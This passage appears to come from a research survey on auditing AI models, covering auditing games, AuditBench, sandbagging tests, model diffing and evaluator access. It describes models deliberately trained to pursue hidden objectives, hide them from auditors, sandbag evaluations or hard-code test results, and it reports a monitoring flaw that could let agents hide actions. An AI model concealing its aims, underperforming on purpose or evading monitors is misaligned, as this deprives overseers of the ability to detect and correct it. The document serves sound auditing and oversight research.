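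Other tests cover some of these gaps. *FineGRAIN* (2025) starts from users' complaints and has 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure. *MetaLogic* (2025) tests Flux.dev and DALL-E 3 on 800 pairs of logically equivalent prompts, such as prompts that differ only in the order of the objects. It uses 1,600 pictures in all, or about one per prompt, so a difference between two pictures could come from the starting noise instead of the wording.

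The choice of score can also hide a failure. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measures robustness by how much an edit to the prompt changes the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text. But Chefer and colleagues point out that a picture of a cat alone can score well for "a cat and a dog". The score might therefore barely change when an edit makes the dog disappear from the picture.

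### Copied training pictures

Some prompts make a generator reproduce a training picture almost exactly. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) notes that this can happen even when the starting noise changes. In medicine, the copy could be a real patient's scan. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025), which studies synthetic chest X-rays, links copying to traces that anonymization leaves in the text.

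That paper also explains how internal signals reveal a copy. Normally, the starting noise has a large influence on the picture. With a memorized prompt, the text takes over and pushes the model towards the same picture each time. A detector can measure this push by comparing the denoiser's two predictions:

$$m_t=\lVert\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\rVert$$

Suppose the grid had only two numbers. If the predictions are (0.5, 0.1) with the prompt and (0.2, −0.3) without it, their difference is (0.3, 0.4) and $m_t$ is 0.5. An ordinary prompt might give 0.05. Because $m_t$ is available from the first denoising step, a developer can stop a suspicious picture before the generator finishes it.

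*Broken Memories* (2026) compares its own detector with this signal and with one based on how evenly each patch spreads its attention over the words. It tests them on three early versions of Stable Diffusion, using 500 prompts known to produce copies and 500 ordinary ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) instead uses how unevenly a picture's log-probability changes in different directions.

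Detection looks easier on a test set where half the prompts produce copies than it would be in real use. *Broken Memories* therefore also reports the share of copies caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. Even that test is lenient if copying is rare, because most alarms would then be false. The copies in the test are also limited to 500 known cases, and undiscovered copies may give a weaker signal.

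A developer can check a flagged prompt by generating several pictures from different starting noise, which doesn't require looking inside the model. If the pictures are nearly identical, the next step is to search the training data for the original.

### Sparse features in image generators

Evidence that sparse autoencoders can find or repair failures is thinner for image generators than for language models, where researchers have added single features and measured how much misbehaviour increased. The clearest use so far is in finding failures, and it doesn't read the generator's activations at all. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on the activations of DINOv2, a separate model that analyses pictures. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from the web, had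 four generators draw new pictures from the captions, and compared the average strength of each feature. If $\bar a_k$ is feature *k*'s average strength in the real pictures and $\bar a'_k$ its average in the generated ones, the score is

$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar a'_k-\bar a_k)}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the averages are equal. The researchers treated features scoring below 0.1 as suppressed and those above 0.9 as exaggerated, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength. The generators suppressed bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated palm trees and wooden backgrounds. One generator, Kandinsky, left out pans that the other three drew correctly. In some pairs, the real and generated pictures had almost the same features, apparently because the generator had copied a familiar template.

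This method can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only if DINOv2 represents the missing concept. It can't locate the cause inside the generator, and Bohacek and colleagues did not test a repair based on the features. Rare concepts tended to have larger errors, much as in *FailureAtlas*.

Other researchers apply autoencoders to the generator itself. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* trains one on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and changes features before the encoded text reaches the denoiser, to see whether the image changes as expected. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) develops a time-aware version for the denoiser, whose activations change from step to step.

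Claims of successful repair need careful checking. *TIDE* (2025) credits earlier work with using sparse autoencoders to reduce hallucinations in diffusion models, and *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) cites a method for erasing concepts. Erasing a concept could stop a generator from drawing something unwanted, but fixing a missing frog would require strengthening a concept. To show that a feature can repair that failure, researchers would have to strengthen it on new prompts, count how often the frog appears, and check that the cat is still there.

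## How much the tools help auditors in controlled tests

Researchers tend to publish the cases in which a tool worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude's Russian replies to badly translated training examples, but one success is little evidence of how many other failures the tool would leave unexplained. Measuring that requires a known fault that investigators haven't been told about. In an auditing game, a red team trains such a fault into a model, auditors investigate the model with an agreed set of tools, and the organisers compare the auditors' findings with what the red team planted. If auditors do better with a tool than without it, the difference is a measure of the tool's value.

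### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known auditing game. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that scores replies by imitating human judges. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five too. These behaviours share only the supposed tendency of reward models to score them highly, so the researchers concluded that Claude had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

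Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams that could search a sample of the training data succeeded.

The teams chatted with the model and listed its oddities. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also wrote the opening words of a secret note for it to continue, and the continuation sometimes revealed that the model was avoiding any mention of reward models. Some teams searched through sparse-autoencoder features. Their breakthrough was finding the few training documents about reward-model flaws, which let them copy the list of flaws from the documents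 or ask the model about them.

The best-performing team found those documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one was found that fires on text about reward-model flaws. Anthropic later repeated the search with an ordinary tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning. Given the same sentence, this tool found the documents equally well, so the team's quick success doesn't prove that it needed to look inside the model.

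The autoencoder worked better than searching the training data when the search started from a symptom. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward-model flaws, and the researchers established that these features helped cause the added chocolate by switching them on and off. However, this was one game with four teams, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. A real failure also may not have a small set of documents that describes its cause.

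The auditors lost a later game, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, in which a red team had trained some of five models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly in tests of ability. The auditors classified one of the five correctly with black-box techniques and probes for deception, and two once they could also fine-tune the models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the five were harmless, so calling every model harmless would have scored higher. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the game, found no single reliable way to detect sandbagging. Extra training on the same kind of task was effective at removing it, but less effective at revealing which models had been doing it.

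### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor and has it investigate 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most replies. Others, such as giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts.

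The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it:

- To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with that behaviour.
- To hide it, they collected replies in which a model admitted the behaviour and rewrote them to remove the admission. Under supervised training, the model learned from the rewritten replies and from 1,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, so that it would not lose the behaviour while learning to hide it. Under Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), it also learned from the original admissions as examples of what to avoid.

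Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9%. The models therefore had to be trained to hide their behaviour, and KTO reduced both rates to about 2% or less.

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model and set the target's standing instructions, and it usually has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another language model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. Each tool gets 896 runs, 16 per target model.

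Three of the tools change how the model receives its prompt. Prefilling lets the auditor write the first words of the reply. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside any chat. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
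|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to weights or activations. A deployer may still be unable to use them, because a chat-only service may not allow raw text completion or let users write the start of a reply.

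Honesty steering, which uses the difference between the activations for an honest and a dishonest answer, was the only white-box tool that consistently made the auditor less effective. Steered models often confessed to misconduct they did not engage in, and the auditor spent its time on these false leads.

The other white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and steering with a direction taken from replies whose opening words invite a confession. On models trained on documents and then given supervised training to hide what they had learned, the average success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and 46.9% across the five white-box tools. Honesty steering lowered that second average because it scored 11 points below chat alone, and the other four tools averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the confession-based steering did best, while the logit lens and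 sparse autoencoders added little on average.

Some of this gain may come from tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the 14 models in this group. One of the six criticises AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs when sparse-autoencoder features on AI governance and regulation guided its questions, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. Internal features can therefore help an auditor find the right subject, but in this example the auditor could also find it without them.

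### The effect of the training method

A tool that works on one model can be useless on another with the same planted behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with supervised hiding, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. On this harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

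Scaffolded text completion had an average success rate of 58.0%, but its results varied widely with how the model was trained. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised hiding and 82.6% on those with KTO, which implies an average of about 31% on conversation-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce parts of them when prompted to continue a text. Most developers will not have trained a faulty model on a written description of its fault, so the tool's lead may not carry over to ordinary failures.

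White-box tools show the same pattern. On conversation-trained models with supervised hiding, the success rate with these tools was within a point of chat alone. With KTO, the tools reduced it by an average of 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only the easiest group, they would have concluded that white-box tools generally help.

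The researchers also checked the auditor's transcripts and found that many KTO models had a fault that had not been planted. These models did not stop at the end of a reply and went on to invent the user's answer. The researchers traced this to the models' training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

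### Evidence that the auditor does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the auditor, by checking whether a tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. The auditor often failed to guess the behaviour correctly even when a tool provided good evidence of it. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

An auditor may hardly use a tool it is given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. With the plain version, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that it found reliably with the scaffolded version. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

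A tool can also draw attention away from methods that work. After reading summaries of Petri's conversations, the auditor asked the target about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. It noticed more often that a model agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone), but it recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. These results come from the first version of Petri with its standard scenarios, which mostly concern sabotage rather than the 14 behaviours in the test.

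Finally, the auditor may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Black-box evidence led to similar mistakes. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

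A more capable auditor might close some of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is not one of Anthropic's strongest models. The results measure how much the tools help this auditor, and a skilled person might get more from the same features.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before the suspect training can look for what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher and colleagues run both versions on ordinary web text and compare the scores they give to each possible next token. For a token *v* after the text *x*, the difference is

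$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x)$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the score from the fine-tuned model and $\ell_{\mathrm{B}}$ the score from the original. Suppose the text is "The weather today is". The original model scores "sunny" at 9.0 and "cake" at 1.0, and the fine-tuned model scores them at 9.1 and 3.5. If these were the only two candidates, the fine-tuned model would write "cake" less than once in 200 tries, so a tester who read only its replies would notice nothing. But the score for "cake" has risen by 2.5 and the score for "sunny" by 0.1. The method lists the tokens with the largest rises at every position, counts how often each token appears in these lists, and gives the most frequent ones to the auditor.

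This method requires both models' output scores but not their activations. In models with planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases in a single pass. It also outperformed an earlier method based on activations, even when most of the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the hidden subject. Kocher and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and Python code, and grouped the tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking and another was about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented training documents, which showed that the tool had detected the format of the training data as well as its subject.

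Researchers have tried two other kinds of model diffing on AuditBench. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* starts from the difference between each table of weights before and after fine-tuning. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits this difference into simple patterns, in order of size:

$$W_{\mathrm{FT}}-W_{\mathrm{B}}=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

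Each *u* and *v* is a direction, and each σ is the size of one pattern. The auditor keeps only the first pattern, adds it to the original weights and talks to the resulting model. Suppose planting a behaviour produced a change of size 4 in one direction, and training the model to hide it produced a change of size 1 in another. Keeping only the larger change would leave a model that has the behaviour but no longer hides it. The paper reports this effect on AuditBench models.

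*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that the method greatly improves on earlier ones for models trained on documents, but stays near the baseline for models trained on conversations. The paper also introduces adversarial decoding, a black-box method that exaggerates the difference in token scores between the fine-tuned model and a reference during generation, so that tokens that normally score too low can appear. It performed as well as the weight-based method. It also works without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead, which matters to outsiders without access to an earlier version.

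All these methods look for any change that fine-tuning made, and the most noticeable change may not be the behaviour the auditor is looking for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two ways of comparing outputs on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Neither detected the assumption, but both reported that the model's replies had become shorter and less detailed. Methods that read only the outputs being compared cannot find a difference that does not appear in them.

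Another approach trains models to report what they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this by adding a small set of weights, and reports a success rate of 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues' revised results put scaffolded text completion at 58.0%, so the lead may be smaller. *WaXup* (2026) uses the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models. It reports that those trained with KTO on conversations stated their hidden behaviour 7.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 44%, which implies a rise from about 17% to 24%.

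*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a limited share of a model's weights on examples related to the suspected behaviour. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model. However, the researchers chose models that showed their behaviour clearly, and an auditor would need to suspect the right subject before choosing the examples.

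### CHIVE: behaviour that nobody planted

A deployer is more likely to meet a fault that nobody intended. Karvonen, whose results Bazzani and Mossing cite, has built a test from such faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a system called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and looks for its cause by editing the prompt. It has four steps:

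1. Sample: run the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: have Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single reply.
3. Investigate: have an agent make about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, one experiment at a time. After each edit, the model answers 30 more times, and another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer.
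4. Verify: have a judge check whether the experiments support the proposed explanation, and discard those that score below 8 out of 10.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that included a function for random numbers. Its parameters were called "max" and "min", and it calculated

$$\lfloor \text{random}\times\text{max}\rfloor+\text{min}$$

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part runs from 0 to 9, so the result runs from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that it ran from 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left everything else alone, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names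 suggested and not on the arithmetic.

This is a robustness failure in the strict sense, because renaming a parameter does not change what the function does. CHIVE also found a less clear-cut case, in which replacing "I love being accepted" with "I'm hooked on being accepted" turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. A complete investigation for the test set cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

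### Can activation tools predict the effect of an edit?

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Opus estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. To keep the answers clear, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the rate changed by at least 50 points, and as false only if it changed by no more than 15.

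The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with two other models also taking the role of predictor.

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

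No tool improved predictions over the transcript alone, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or token positions made no detectable difference, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings.

One reason is that the tools describe what the model represents but rarely how one thing causes another. The researchers examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, and found that it stated the causal link explicitly for only three. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of these claims and for 30% of claims in which the edit had no effect. But the hints mostly repeated what Opus could already read in the transcript, and adding them to its predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

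The tools changed Opus's predictions but did not improve them overall. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

A single misleading description of a model's activations could steer the auditor away from the right cause. When a user asked Gemma about goals on the streaming site Twitch, it called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, but the descriptions of its activations referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that the name came from an association with a celebrity, and lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing the default removed the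 behaviour.

In another case, the descriptions helped. Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The researchers asked whether adding a requirement to answer in natural language would correct this. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from those that only encode it, so Opus lowered its probability of a correction from 0.50 to 0.25. Gemma did keep recommending the wrong kind of model.

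Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help investigators think of an explanation. They took published successes of natural-language autoencoders, including cases of Claude replying in the wrong language and ignoring a tool result, and described only the behaviour to two older versions of Opus. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least six of ten attempts. For the ignored tool result, it was the first guess every time. Investigators may therefore have less trouble thinking of the right explanation than distinguishing it from wrong ones.

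After training on the results of past edits, Qwen3-8B predicted how new edits would affect its own behaviour about as well as Opus did from the transcript. But a Llama model trained on the same results predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. Qwen had apparently learned general patterns in its behaviour, and access to its own internal state gave it no detectable advantage.

### How far the results apply to robustness failures

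All the tools in this test were read-only, so the predictor could look at activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues imposed this rule because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and editing the activations would nearly do so. The rule excludes activation patching and steering, the methods that provide the best evidence of causes. This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' success with counterfactual simulation, because they changed activations and started from a description of how the model solved the task. The test also did not cover attribution graphs, which are meant to show how one feature affects another.

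The choice of cases favours black-box testing too. CHIVE includes only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of replies and has a clear cause that a prompt edit could demonstrate. Internal evidence would be more valuable for a failure that occurs once in a million prompts, or for finding out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. The CHIVE results don't show how the tools would perform on those problems, but the tools' failure on easier questions, where researchers can check the answers, is a reason to be cautious about using them on harder ones.

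White-box tools look somewhat better in AuditBench, which may be partly due to how its models were made. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can leave traces even on unrelated text, like the raised score for "cake" in a sentence about the weather. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that this makes narrowly fine-tuned models unrealistically easy to investigate. An auditor can succeed by looking in the activations for any concept unrelated to the prompt. That strategy would not have explained Gemma's mistake about random numbers, because two words in the prompt caused it.

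Most of AuditBench's planted behaviours are also not robustness failures. A model that flatters every user behaves consistently, so no harmless change of wording exposes a fault. The model that praises only Anthropic researchers is closer to a robustness failure, because its feedback depends on who the user claims to be. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this behaviour. With scaffolded user sampling, the auditor found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with supervised hiding, and in 14 of 16 on its conversation-trained counterpart. When the target model wrote messages as a user, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how the model treated different users.

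Audits can also mislead when someone has instructed the model to deceive the auditor. Accidental robustness failures involve no such instruction, so for them it is more useful to measure how much a tool shortens the search. Researchers could test this on cases from CHIVE's investigations. They could give two agents the original prompt and let both edit it freely, but allow only one to read or change activations. They could then count how many edits each agent needs to find the words responsible for the failure.

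## What developers, deployers and outside auditors can inspect

A bank whose assistant runs on a closed model can't trace a wrong answer through the model's activations, because the developer keeps them private. The developer can read every activation but may still not know why the answer was wrong. A contract or law could give the bank access to the activations, but the developer needs better methods for interpreting them.

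The remedy for a failure depends on which of these obstacles makes it hard to explain. Phi-4's weights are public, so its failure on the reworded bookshelf problem is hard to explain only because the model is hard to interpret. Other questions have simple answers that a developer may not have shared, such as which version of the model replied on a given day, whether a filter blocked the message, or whether anyone tested the model on Scots.

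### What each party can see

Access varies with the provider and the contract, so the table gives only the usual position for a closed model.

| Material | Developer | Deployer using an API | Outside auditor | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paired prompts, failure rates, black-box red-teaming |
| Reasoning text | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Finding the step where an answer went wrong |
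| Token probabilities | Yes | With some APIs | Sometimes | Confidence scores, forecasts of rare failures |
| Activations | Yes | No | Rarely | Probes, decoding, patching, steering |
| Weights | Yes | No | Rarely | Gradient-guided search, integrated gradients, fine-tuning attacks |
| Training data | Yes | No | Rarely | Search for the source of a failure and, with the weights, influence functions |

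An API is a connection through which one company's software sends prompts to another company's model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. A deployer of an open-weight model can see everything in the table except the training data, which the developer may not have published. Reasoning text, which some models write before they answer, is itself an output and may leave out what determined the answer.

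Outside auditors often have much the same access as customers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often limit auditors to black-box access, sometimes with reasoning text. Auditors also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

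### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access. Some of the best evidence for their argument comes from Che and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to bring back hazardous knowledge that prompt attacks had failed to recover. Che and colleagues also point out that a real attacker may be able to modify a model if its weights are public or stolen, or if the developer offers fine-tuning through an API. In those cases, a test that changes the weights is realistic. Such tests are informative even for models that attackers can't modify, because a few underlying dimensions accounted for much of the variation in how well the tested models resisted both tampering and prompt attacks.

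Deeper access can also correct an unfairly bad result. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who tests the commercial product sees the model and its filters together, and that rate limits may leave too few replies for reliable statistics. Token probabilities help when replies are limited. A tester who samples 100 replies to each of two prompts can't reliably tell a 90% chance of a right answer from a 95% chance. If the answer is a single token, the tester can read both probabilities from one run per prompt.

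### Security, secrecy, cost and results

Developers' main objection is that access can leak sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues warn that even token probabilities can reveal a model's architecture. The model calculates scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens from an activation of a few thousand numbers, using the same table of weights each time. The number of linearly independent score lists therefore can't exceed the length of the activation, which is the layer's width. An outsider who collects enough lists can find that width by counting the independent ones. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could learn far more sensitive things, such as how to get past the developer's safeguards.

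Trade secrets cause disputes over publication as well as access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Proposed precautions include having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But the information a company most wants to protect can be what evaluators need to judge its model's risks.

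Access also takes time from security staff and engineers, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The benefit is uncertain because, in controlled tests, white-box tools helped auditors with some planted faults but did not improve predictions of how a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box tests don't depend on how a model works inside. So an auditor can run the same test on a competitor's model or next year's version, while a probe has to be refitted for each. This is a good reason to start with outputs, but it doesn't answer the argument about tampering or hidden triggers. The objections are also weak against disclosures that take less effort, such as test results for each dialect or a model version that stays fixed during an audit.

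### Access without handing over the weights

Developers can allow some white-box tests without sharing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues describe structured access, in which an evaluator sends requests through a special API and the developer's servers run the tests. For example, an evaluator might ask the server to copy one activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, and return only the resulting answer.

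In a stricter arrangement, the auditor writes the test and the developer runs it. The auditor has to trust the results, but can include prompts it has already run through the public API and check that the answers match. Cryptographic methods and secure enclaves (sealed areas of a computer that keep data private during a calculation) could reduce the need for trust. Charnock and colleagues think these techniques must become more efficient before they can work reliably on large models.

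Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

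The pilot is good evidence for giving evaluators code and documents, but not for reading activations, because the flaws were in the software around the models. It also shows that the public may see little of an audit, since OpenAI received a 61-page report and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary.

### A bank whose customers write in dialect

Suppose a bank in Glasgow runs its assistant on a closed model through an API. Some customers write "The machine's kept ma caird" where others write "The machine has kept my card", and the bank wants to know whether the first group gets worse help. It can find out a good deal by itself:

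1. Take real customer questions, with personal details removed, and have dialect speakers write each one both ways. A second speaker checks that the meaning is the same.
2. Send both versions to the assistant with the same settings and instructions that customers get.
3. Have people grade the replies without seeing which version of the question produced them.
4. Count the pairs in which only one version got a right answer.
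5. In the failing messages, change the spelling, vocabulary and grammar separately to see which one matters.

The fourth step uses only the pairs that disagree, because the others provide no evidence of a difference. Suppose that 500 pairs give these results:

| | Dialect version right | Dialect version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard version right** | 430 | 38 |
| **Standard version wrong** | 14 | 18 |

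The assistant is right on 93.6% of the standard messages and 88.8% of the dialect ones. If dialect made no difference, the 52 pairs where it gets only one version right should split roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 38 to 14, in either direction, would happen by chance about once in 800 such tests, so the bank can be fairly confident that the gap is real for messages like these. It should repeat the test for each dialect it cares about, since an average over all of them could hide a bad result for one. If customers dictate their messages, it should also test the speech recogniser separately, because the recogniser may have changed "caird" to "cared" before the message reached the model.

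The bank needs the developer's help with several other questions:

- Which dialects did the developer test, and what were the results for each?
- Can the bank keep using the version it has tested, and how much notice will it get before a change?
- Does a filter screen messages before they reach the model, and does it block dialect messages more often?
- Will the developer run white-box tests on the bank's paired messages and share the results?

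With an open-weight model, the bank could run those white-box tests itself. For example, the bank could overwrite the activation at "caird" with the one saved at "card" and see whether the answer improves. If it does, the model probably failed to recognise "caird". But the bank could learn much the same thing by changing "caird" to "card" in the dialect message, which needs only black-box access.

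The larger benefits of an open-weight model are practical. The bank could keep the same version indefinitely, fine-tune it on dialect messages, and train a probe to flag doubtful replies. The probe's training data would have to include dialect, because probes often lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. But the bank would have to run the model securely and maintain its own safeguards. It also couldn't use tests on an open-weight model to explain the closed one, so it would get these benefits only by switching.

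### Whether current rules require access to internals

Neither the EU's code of practice, nor Illinois's new audit law, nor the companies' own pledges guarantee outside auditors access to a model's internals in every case. The EU code comes closest, but signing it is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies whose models fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules.

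The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to test whether their safeguards hold up under attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Signatories must normally involve independent evaluators and give them adequate access, including to activations, gradients and token scores "as appropriate". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer could withhold activations if it can justify relying on other tests. Evaluators should also have enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as suitable for most cases.

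After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, any reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list does not include activations. Signatories generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

None of this gives the Glasgow bank any rights. The four systemic risks that every signatory must consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also counts unreliable performance and discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk, but a developer would have to decide that dialect failures were serious enough to qualify. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and reach an appropriate level of robustness, as Owotogbe and colleagues explain, but an ordinary customer-service assistant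 may not count as high-risk.

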